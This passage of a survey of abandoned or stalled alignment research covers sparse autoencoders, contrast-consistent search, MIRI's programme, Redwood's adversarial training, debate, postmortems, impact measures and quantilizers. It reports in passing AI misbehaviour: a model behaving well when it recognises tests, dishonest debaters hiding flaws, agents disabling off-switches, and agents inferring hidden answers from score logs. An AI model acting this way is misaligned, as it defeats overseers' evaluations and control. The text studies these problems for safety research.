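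Kantamneni and colleagues presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, so a negative result about SAEs could pass peer review at a leading venue. This fits the suggestion by Karl and colleagues that people value negative results about an established method more than failures of a new one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the DeepMind post, and both studies used SAEs that DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. These ties make hostility to the method an unlikely explanation for the results, but they also make the two sets of experiments less independent than experiments by unrelated groups would be.

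### What the experiments could not settle

The DeepMind post drew much discussion, and the LessWrong moderators promoted it partly because it reported both negative results and a change of plan. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, appreciated the experiments but disagreed about what they tested. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly split activations into understandable concepts might not produce better sparse probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts, which is more a claim about classification than about SAEs.

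Marks also thought that some of the evidence counted against interpretability more broadly. He argued that if a baseline that requires no understanding of the model does a job well, every method that relies on understanding is less necessary for that job. Nanda replied that the probing results were only part of why he had changed his mind. He said he would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to linear ones, but a large gap suggested that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

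In another reply, a commenter suggested that SAEs might have found the right concepts after all. A model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A linear probe learns the benchmark's version because it is trained on the benchmark's labels, while an SAE might find the model's version and score lower as a result. The model's version could be more useful for predicting what the model will do, so the commenter proposed testing SAEs on predictions of the model's future behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

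A reader of the *Takeaways* post raised a related concern about using one layer for every task. If the model represents a concept clearly only at some other layer, a probe with a few SAE features will do badly, while an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals. One of the researchers agreed that this could favour ordinary probes but doubted that it made much difference. The researcher also conceded that the results were not very important to anyone who wanted SAEs only to discover unexpected features.

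I think the objections succeed against a broad conclusion that SAEs have failed as a way to study models.

There is much less support for the narrower hope that SAE features would make better detectors, because experiments tested this directly in many settings and the features failed to do better in nearly all of them. A newcomer planning another sparse SAE probe for a concept with plenty of labelled examples would probably be disappointed, but SAEs may still be useful for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to label.

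### What happened to the wave

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a further shift, away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards measurable progress on specific safety problems. The team said that, in a strictly technical sense, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

SAEs were the team's main cautionary example. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and now thought it had made significant tactical errors. It had tracked reconstruction and sparsity without knowing what level of error would make an SAE useful, and said it had learned far more from practical tasks. It still considered SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things in a model. In a footnote, the team mentioned a counterexample to the probing results, in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, although they were worse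 when the data was only in English.

The Google DeepMind team also described a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team wrote that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to help with this kind of task, but SAEs did not beat the simpler method.

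Even this team did not drop SAEs entirely. Three weeks after the announcement, a post introduced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. A team can release tools for others while giving the research lower priority, but this team's SAE releases show no clear stop.

Work on SAEs continued elsewhere. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, from October 2026, cites at least 25 works on SAEs and closely related methods dated 2025, and at least 25 dated 2026. The count is rough because the survey doesn't cover every paper and some works dated 2026 had appeared earlier as preprints. It can't show whether output rose or fell, but it rules out a collapse.

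Conference data cannot settle the question yet. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracks topics across 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences, but its data stop in 2025. Researchers submitted most of that year's papers before or soon after DeepMind's March post, so any effect would show up mainly in 2026. The five conferences also accepted about 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024, so a topic could gain papers even as its share of the total fell.

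Much of the newer work examines whether SAEs can be trusted. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If a partly random SAE does about as well, a good score is weak evidence that the trained one has found meaningful features.

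Three later papers have a similar theme: *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026) and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). The DeepMind team had recommended more research on the limits of SAEs, but these papers might well have appeared anyway.

One prominent team reduced its SAE work, but the wave had not ended by October 2026. Many studies in the 2026 survey apply SAEs to ordinary language-processing problems, such as searching documents in several languages. Alignment researchers could therefore be leaving the topic while other academics take it up, and a count of papers would not show this change. No count of the alignment researchers still working on SAEs is available to settle the question.

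### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method for extracting knowledge from models, met a more fundamental objection. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find a probe that could distinguish true statements from false ones without any labelled examples. Such a probe would be useful if models came to represent facts that people could not check.

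CCS starts from pairs of statements that cannot both be true, such as the same question followed by "yes" and by "no". Call the two versions x⁺ and x⁻, and let p be the probability of truth that the probe assigns to each. The method trains the probe to make the sum of two terms small:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term of the CCS loss penalises a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

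Truth is not the only property with this structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the question can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could answer 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ whenever the question mentions a dog, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two answers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, although the probe has learned nothing about truth.

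The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still favour truth in practice. The researchers therefore tested CCS on prompts with a conspicuous distraction added. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with one of two words, chosen at random, and CCS often learned to detect the word. In another, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS often predicted her opinion instead of the correct answer. Probes trained on labelled data were still accurate, so the activations contained the relevant information. The researchers concluded that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent, which may or may not be knowledge.

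The CCS result is stronger evidence of a dead end than the SAE experiments. A better-trained SAE might have better features, but more training cannot make the CCS loss distinguish truth from other properties that satisfy it equally well. The DeepMind researchers also documented the end of their own involvement in a forum post that accompanied the paper, saying that they had been keen to use CCS but now thought it unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment.

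The wider problem stayed open, and researchers tried other approaches. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues searched for sets of answers that a model could predict from one another and that did not contradict each other, then trained the model on those answers. Like CCS, their method used consistency in place of labels, and it had a similar limitation, failing when the desired concept was not already prominent in the model. The DeepMind paper and post document why one group lost interest in CCS, but they cannot show why others did, or how many had been using it.

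## Endings reported in forum posts and organisational updates

Google DeepMind announced in a forum post that it was scaling back its SAE research, and described the experiments behind the decision. Other groups have reported failures in posts and annual updates, though the amount of evidence they give varies widely. In 2020, a research institute announced that its main programme had largely failed, but didn't describe what the programme had built. In the same year, two researchers described a flaw in their own method so precisely that another group later designed a new version of the method to address it.

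### MIRI's undisclosed programme

From 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside this theory. The new work became its largest focus.

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 Update* that the organisation was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern neural networks by making many small changes to their weights. The alternative had to be just as general but also produce systems that people could understand and direct. MIRI also wanted to build parts of cognition in a transparent form and to test in software some alignment problems deeper than those researchers had tested before.

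Soares said that the ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and himself, and that the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. He also said that he had solved the original version of an older MIRI problem, and that a paper on it would be out soon, or "at least, eventually".

Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be sorting photographs of cats any time soon. The aim was "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. A team can make a lot of progress by that standard and still have little to demonstrate. Soares accepted that, for now, people would have to judge the work mostly on abstract arguments.

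He withheld the technical details. Under a new policy, MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Part of the reason was a fear of speeding up AI development. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic guarantees a bound on a calculation's rounding error but doesn't make computers faster, so MIRI would want to share ideas like it widely. Probability theory cannot classify images by itself, but it helped researchers invent the systems that can. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and he thought this called for caution and possibly very long delays before sharing them.

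Soares also thought secrecy would help the research. Staff had reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted they would gain much from half-formed ideas. But he expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get feedback and raise money, and others might waste time rediscovering results it withheld.

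In December 2019, MIRI described steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory behind it.

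A newcomer who wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent needs to know whether MIRI implemented a sound idea badly or the theory was flawed. In the first case, somebody should probably try again, but in the second, another attempt could waste years. Soares could not settle the question. MIRI announced the ending and gave a reason, but no evidence that an outsider could check. The update leaves out the designs and the failed attempts, which might have let other people form a view.

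Readers were even unsure what had ended. One forum user took the statement to mean that MIRI was giving up its whole approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that it was scaling back only the directions from 2017. MIRI was still publishing theory, including two new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents, but it warned that its public work did not represent its overall research. The failed programme had not stopped completely either. Some staff left and others moved to new experiments, but some were trying to rescue the work, and MIRI supported it on a small scale in 2021 and 2022.

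Secrecy is harder to justify once a project has failed, since a method that doesn't work is unlikely to speed up anyone else's AI. But a failed method can still contain a useful trick, and Soares still had some hope for the theory. MIRI could perhaps have released a list of the approaches it was sure it had finished with, but this would have taken time from people who believed they had little.

Even before the policy, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a donor guide covering research from 2017, criticised MIRI for leaving much of its work as posts on a technical forum instead of turning it into papers. This made the work extremely hard for outsiders to evaluate, which was bad for funders and for people who wanted to enter the field, though outsiders could at least still read the posts. The same reviewer praised researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for concluding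 that their own method would not scale, and noted that people seldom publish negative results.

When MIRI held a fundraiser in late 2025, its first in six years, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over the previous several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving the hours spent, the general kind of project and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee thought that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

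The commenter then asked which projects had been justifiable failures. Speaking personally, the employee named a research push of 2020 and 2021, presumably the programme from 2017 or its last phase. The employee thought it had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The employee's lessons were that a project needs an owner with a clear vision, that small and clear projects work out more often, and that MIRI's estimates of its own chances are fairly accurate. The employee gave no figures for the last claim and admitted that the answer felt "sort of useless".

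The exchange added nothing about what the team had tried. The cost of the team's work is also unclear. MIRI's total spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, but that figure covers all of the institute's work.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research disclosed far more about a project that fell short. It described the plan in *Redwood Research's current project* while the work was under way, and in 2022 it released a paper, the data and the trained models.

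In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system that could continue a story without ever describing an injury. Injuries stood in for the rare, disastrous actions that a future AI system must never take. They gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it propose a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high.

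The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, about 10% of which were injurious. They then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. They ran three rounds of attacks.

| Attack | How the team looked for mistakes | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored below 5% | 1,492 | 46% |
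| Paraphrase | GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, reworded the manual examples, and the team kept versions that the classifier accepted | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors edited passages with software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements | 4,904 | 62% |

The finished filter blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, and so rejected more than half of the proposed sentences. Human raters still found the remaining sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

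The final classifier missed two injuries in a test on 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of which described injuries. A version without adversarial training had also missed two. The strict threshold accounted for nearly all of the low miss rate, and the test was too small to detect a modest further improvement from adversarial training. With two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

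The difference was clearer under deliberate attack. Contractors with the editing tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier's failures also seemed milder. In small samples, the most blatant passage that fooled the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the most blatant that fooled the final one only hinted that somebody's father was dead.

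In its first blog post about these results, Redwood presented them as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide different goals. A commenter asked whether the project had worked, since the attack time had only doubled and he had hoped for an improvement of orders of magnitude. A team member replied that he had also hoped for more.

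Later in 2022, the team published a more candid account. The team had aimed to build a system with no failures that anyone could find, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random text or eliminated the worst failures. The researchers added a note to their first post saying they regretted its tone.

They also reported a new failure, in which one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and got a passage past the filter. In the passage, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The team found that the classifier had learned very little from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples harmless, although contractors had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious.

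The researchers suggested several causes. They had asked contractors to get the lowest possible score, which led the contractors to write borderline injuries, so the training data contained few blatant ones. They had updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks rather than the injuries. A small model could also fail because it misunderstood a story, which reveals little about whether a capable model would avoid harm that it did understand.

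Another team could use most of these lessons, which include rewarding contractors for finding blatant failures, retraining after every small batch of attacks, and choosing a task in which only a competent model can do harm.

Ziegler and colleagues thought their choices might explain the outcome, and they did not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails. The result is therefore closer to inconclusive than to a dead end. The injury project still has a documented ending. When a reader asked why it was over, given the many ideas for improving it, a team member replied that making the changes would basically mean starting again and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks.

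The documented ending applies only to this project. The team said it was still excited about adversarial training and would continue with tasks that a computer could check automatically. Outside critics later understood Redwood to have largely dropped the subject. The injury results alone can't explain that decision, because the researchers had decided to carry on after seeing them.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

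In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which has made the better case.

The judge doesn't have to read a whole argument if the debaters can point to its weakest part. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The opposing debater says which half contains the flaw, then which quarter, and so on. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. In the idealised mathematical version, this lets a judge with limited time settle questions whose full solutions would be far too long to read.

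Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They had already changed the rules to fix several problems, such as evasive answers. But they found that a dishonest debater could often argue for a false conclusion through a long series of steps that each looked plausible, and neither side knew where the error was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

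An honest debater faced with such an argument can only insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. Random checks hardly help, because if one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano gave a simplified example with a huge number that nobody has factored. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains none. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which.

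They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough to stay correct despite a few errors. They believed that people could not justify many important decisions with either kind. The original hope for debate had, in effect, rested on the assumption that debaters had unlimited computing power.

The evidence included diagrams of dishonest and honest arguments, examples from debates and a general recipe for building more. However, one linked document was private, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that the team had not tested this systematically. Anyone who doubted the result could still follow the recipe on a new question. The Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* also brought the problem to a wider audience.

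Barnes and Christiano published a negative result on debate, the obfuscated arguments problem, but did not say they were giving up on the method. Other researchers also kept working on it. One responded to the problem in a post that called debate probably the most exciting direction in safety research. A reader later asked whether obfuscated arguments explained the declining interest in amplification, a related method.

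Later theorists started from the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, analysed it using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a version of debate designed to deal with such arguments.

One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the factoring example, it could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. To show that an estimate was wrong, the prover would have to know which range contained a factor, but it is no better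 at factoring than the estimator.

Under the protocol, an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. A prover with a true answer may therefore still lose if the answer depends on a long and fragile argument.

Commenters disagree about how much this solves. One admired the mathematics but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem, and called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Someone suggested in reply that many people did have something to learn from it, because obfuscation might stop an honest debater from proving a true claim and yet not let a dishonest one prove a false claim. Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works well in training real models, and the resources it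 requires could decide whether anyone uses it.

Barnes and Christiano had described exactly how debate failed, so Brown-Cohen and his colleagues could work on that problem. MIRI's statement from the same year contained no comparable description for other researchers to work from.

### Two recent postmortems

A detailed account of a failure can still leave out the research. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, an organiser's account from December 2025, describes the Moonshot Alignment Program, in which participants were meant to spend up to five weeks on the hardest parts of alignment. It attracted 298 sign-ups, and about half of the applicants had doctorates, but only about 15 people took part.

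The organiser blamed a disorganised start that came two weeks late. The team had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then discovered that only the organiser could give it. A colleague built software to rank the applications, but keeping it running took several days, longer than ranking them by hand would have. The reading guides for each research track also took much more work than expected. Next time, the organiser planned to allow at least three months for preparation, promise feedback to only 50 people and begin with a simple reading list.

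This advice would help anyone planning a similar programme. But the postmortem doesn't explain what the 15 participants worked on or whether any of their ideas failed, so researchers can't learn from it which approaches to avoid. The organiser was also planning another attempt, so this was the failure of one event rather than the end of a line of research. A commenter praised the decision to fail visibly, partly because it teaches other people which mistakes to avoid, and the postmortem does this for mistakes in organising.

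Coordinal Research, a start-up that wanted to automate safety research, left a fuller record when its founder wound it down in 2026. A researcher would ask its platform to repeat a published experiment with a change, and AI agents would write the code, run it and return a report. The company raised $125,000, and its founder parted ways with two co-founders, one after the other. A large funder then turned down a request for $1 million.

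Most of the founder's lessons concern running a company. Small grants can keep a project going without being enough to fund the work, and the founder had built too much before showing it to anyone. People choosing a research topic can learn more from the founder's conclusion that large AI companies would build most general tools for safety research anyway, and faster than a small outside group could. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had already replaced one of Coordinal's early tools.

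The postmortem also includes technical results. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, on a scale where 1 matches a reference solution. The runs cost about $30,000. The founder excluded outliers and noted that newer models already matched or beat these scores. The postmortem warns people who build such tests that an agent that can read its score logs may be able to work out the hidden answers by repeated guessing.

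These results suggest that Coordinal's technical work was improving when the company closed. The founder documented the reasons for stopping in detail, but they were mainly money, exhaustion and competition from larger developers. Coordinal's failure is therefore little evidence that the other groups still trying to automate safety research will fail too.

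## Ideas that faded or were absorbed without a stated end

Coordinal's founder publicly explained why the company closed. Explanations are harder to find for many older ideas on lists of inactive work. One inventor published his reasons for leaving in a personal essay about his mistakes as a doctoral student, where few people would look for them.

Researchers developed impact measures, quantilizers, assistance games, iterated amplification and market making mostly between 2016 and 2020. All five were meant to keep a capable AI system safe even though people cannot write down everything they want from it or check everything it does.

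### Impact measures

An impact measure scores how much an AI system's action changes its surroundings, so that designers can penalise large changes. A robot told only to clean a room might break a vase because nobody thought to tell it not to. A good impact measure would discourage this without a list of everything people care about.

Alexander Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, worked on the problem from spring 2018 to June 2022. Earlier researchers had measured changes in the state of the world, but Turner wanted to measure changes in what the agent could still achieve. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave the example of spilled paint, which interferes with every objective that requires a clean floor. They reasoned that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designers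 meant.

Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent maximises R_AUP in place of its task reward R:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

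Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In this invented example, a robot can carry a box straight through a vase or take a slightly slower route around it. λ is 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments.

| | Do nothing | Through the vase | Around the vase |
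|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable value, goal 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Attainable value, goal 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Attainable value, goal 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUP reward | 0 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The penalty makes the robot go around the vase, which it would otherwise break for an extra 0.10. The change from 6 to 7 counts against the robot even though it is a gain. Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses because they also wanted to discourage an agent from escaping shutdown, which would make it better able to pursue its goals.

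They also had to choose what to compare each action with. If the comparison is a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a rubbish conveyor might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, to bring the world back to how it would have been. AUP therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

The researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where an agent might push a crate irreversibly into a corner or bump into a person. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent cautious. But the basic version failed a test in which the agent had two time steps to disable an off-switch before being shut down. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, with each later step discounted by a further 0.4%. Disabling the switch at the first step has a value of 250. Doing nothing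 has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than shutting down. The researchers proposed to fix this by comparing outcomes several steps ahead.

In 2020 Turner published experiments in which AUP also worked in larger and more chaotic game environments. He later stopped working on AUP, though no experiment had failed. The serious objections were about whether the method could ever work outside a game.

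Turner collected many of these objections himself. Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team had written that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. In 2019 Turner asked other forum users why someone might think so, and the replies are in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One respondent worried that in the real world an impact measure would mostly track things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Random auxiliary goals would make this worse, since most would reward particular arrangements of molecules.

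The same respondent raised butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work can change which people are born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People deal with this by holding one another responsible only for effects they could have predicted. An agent that followed this rule might deliberately cause harm through unpredictable chains of events.

An impact measure could avoid both problems if it described the world roughly as people do and ignored everything else. But another respondent suspected that teaching a machine such a description would take about as much human input as teaching it human values directly, and a machine that had learned those values would not need an impact measure. Rohin Shah, quoted in one reply, thought it would be very hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values and prevent every catastrophe while still letting the system do useful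 work.

In a footnote to his opening post, Turner quoted Paul Christiano, who questioned when anyone would need such a measure. Christiano thought it would help mainly if people had the technology to transform the world quickly, had all decided not to, and were worried about doing it by accident, which he considered quite unlikely.

Turner agreed with part of this. In an essay on the weak points of his own approach, he wrote that the first person to discard the impact measure, or to set the agent's aggressiveness too high, "ends the game". But he gave a 65% probability that some version of AUP would solve the problem of side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, provided the agents were less capable than people. He gave a 25% probability that some simple formula would prevent catastrophes.

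His last works on the subject, a workshop paper and his doctoral thesis, appeared in 2022. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* showed that a penalty of this general kind is the right solution to a game in which the agent learns its true objective only later. The thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, included the grid-world results and presented them as evidence that the method has desirable properties.

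In a retrospective on his PhD that same year, TurnTrout called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence. He wrote that he should have quit working on impact measures much earlier, and that he had preferred comfortable work with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good. He had recently become excited about a new theory of how human values form, and had lost hope in AUP, iterated amplification and several other established proposals at about the same time. But he admitted he had no specific objection to any of them based on the new theory. He suspected that he had never had much hope for the older ideas, and could admit it only once he had something else to believe in.

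Another researcher replied that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and had also moved on from them.

Two people who had worked on the topic said publicly that they had left it. Turner gave reasons, but neither gave evidence that an outsider could check, so this counts as an announced ending. A newcomer who read only the papers and the thesis would find encouraging experiments and no sign that their author had given up.

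Turner gave a clearer reason in October 2024, when he wrote that AI had developed differently from how he had imagined between 2018 and 2021. At that time he expected a longer path through robotics and agents trained in simulated games. The old examples now seemed "quaint" to him. He thought it unlikely that a robot running on a language model would understand that its owner wanted a clean room and still smash the vases to finish sooner. It might break one by accident, through lack of skill.

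Others continued to write about AUP. A review, *Low impact agency* (2023), restated the AUP formula and noted that it also gives an agent less reason to gather power or improve itself. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for language-model agents. They named three limits of the original: designers must compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, have no principled way to choose λ, and get no guarantee about how often the agent does harm. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjusts λ as mistakes occur. Turner mentioned none of these three limits when he explained why he left, so Overman and Bayati would not have learned from his explanations what to fix.

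### Quantilizers and the KL penalty

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick actions whose value is overestimated. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a way to optimise less hard. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks these actions by estimated value and picks one at random from a chosen top fraction, such as the best 10%.

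Within the best fraction, each action's probability goes up by a factor of 1/q, and every other action gets probability zero:

P_q(a) = P(a)/q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. Now let c(a) be the true cost of an action, which may be unknown but is never negative. The expected cost is

E_q[c] = Σₐ P_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ P(a) c(a) = (1/q) E_P[c]

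If the careful person causes a disaster once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer with q at 1% causes one at most once in 1,000. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is. But it weakens as q shrinks, and with q at 0.001% it no longer rules out a disaster every time.

Long tasks also weaken quantilization. An agent that quantilizes each of five steps separately, with q at 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as before. Designers could avoid this by having the agent rank and sample whole plans, but they would then need a trusted distribution over those plans.

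*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied a related rule to agents that receive a false reward in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. Suppose 190 states really have a high reward and 10 only appear to. The agent ends up in one of those 10 states 5% of the time, while an agent that seeks the highest observed reward might go straight to one of them. The paper's regret bound shows that the agent loses little when few states are corrupt.

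Theorists were still working on the idea in 2022, when Turner formally defined it in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. In the LessWrong thread on abandoned ideas, a respondent argued that AI developers had reinvented it by accident.

The claim concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. They often add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the original model π₀. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

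E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

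Quantilizers and KL penalties both start from a known distribution and shift probability towards higher scores. A quantilizer raises the probability of everything above its cut-off by the same factor, however high the score. A KL penalty lets the factor grow exponentially with the reward, so it lacks the fixed factor that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on.

Suppose the original model would give a certain harmful answer once in a billion tries, but the reward model greatly overrates it. Training raises the answer's probability to 1% and lowers all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is then only about 0.15, because the trained model behaves as before 99% of the time, but the harmful answer is ten million times as likely. A quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q of answers has a divergence of ln(1/q). At the same divergence, it would keep the best 86% of answers and could make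 the harmful one at most 16% more likely.

Capping the reward restores a limited guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, no answer becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely. If R is 10 and β is 0.5, that limit is about 485 million, which is too large to be reassuring.

The starting distributions also differ. Taylor's guarantee depends on P being safe to sample from. A pretrained language model imitates all kinds of text, including text by people who mean harm, and developers apply the penalty without first establishing that π₀ is safe.

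Repeated training can also weaken the penalty, as the respondent in the thread warned. If each round starts from the previous round's model and uses the same reward, the best model after k rounds gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β), so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

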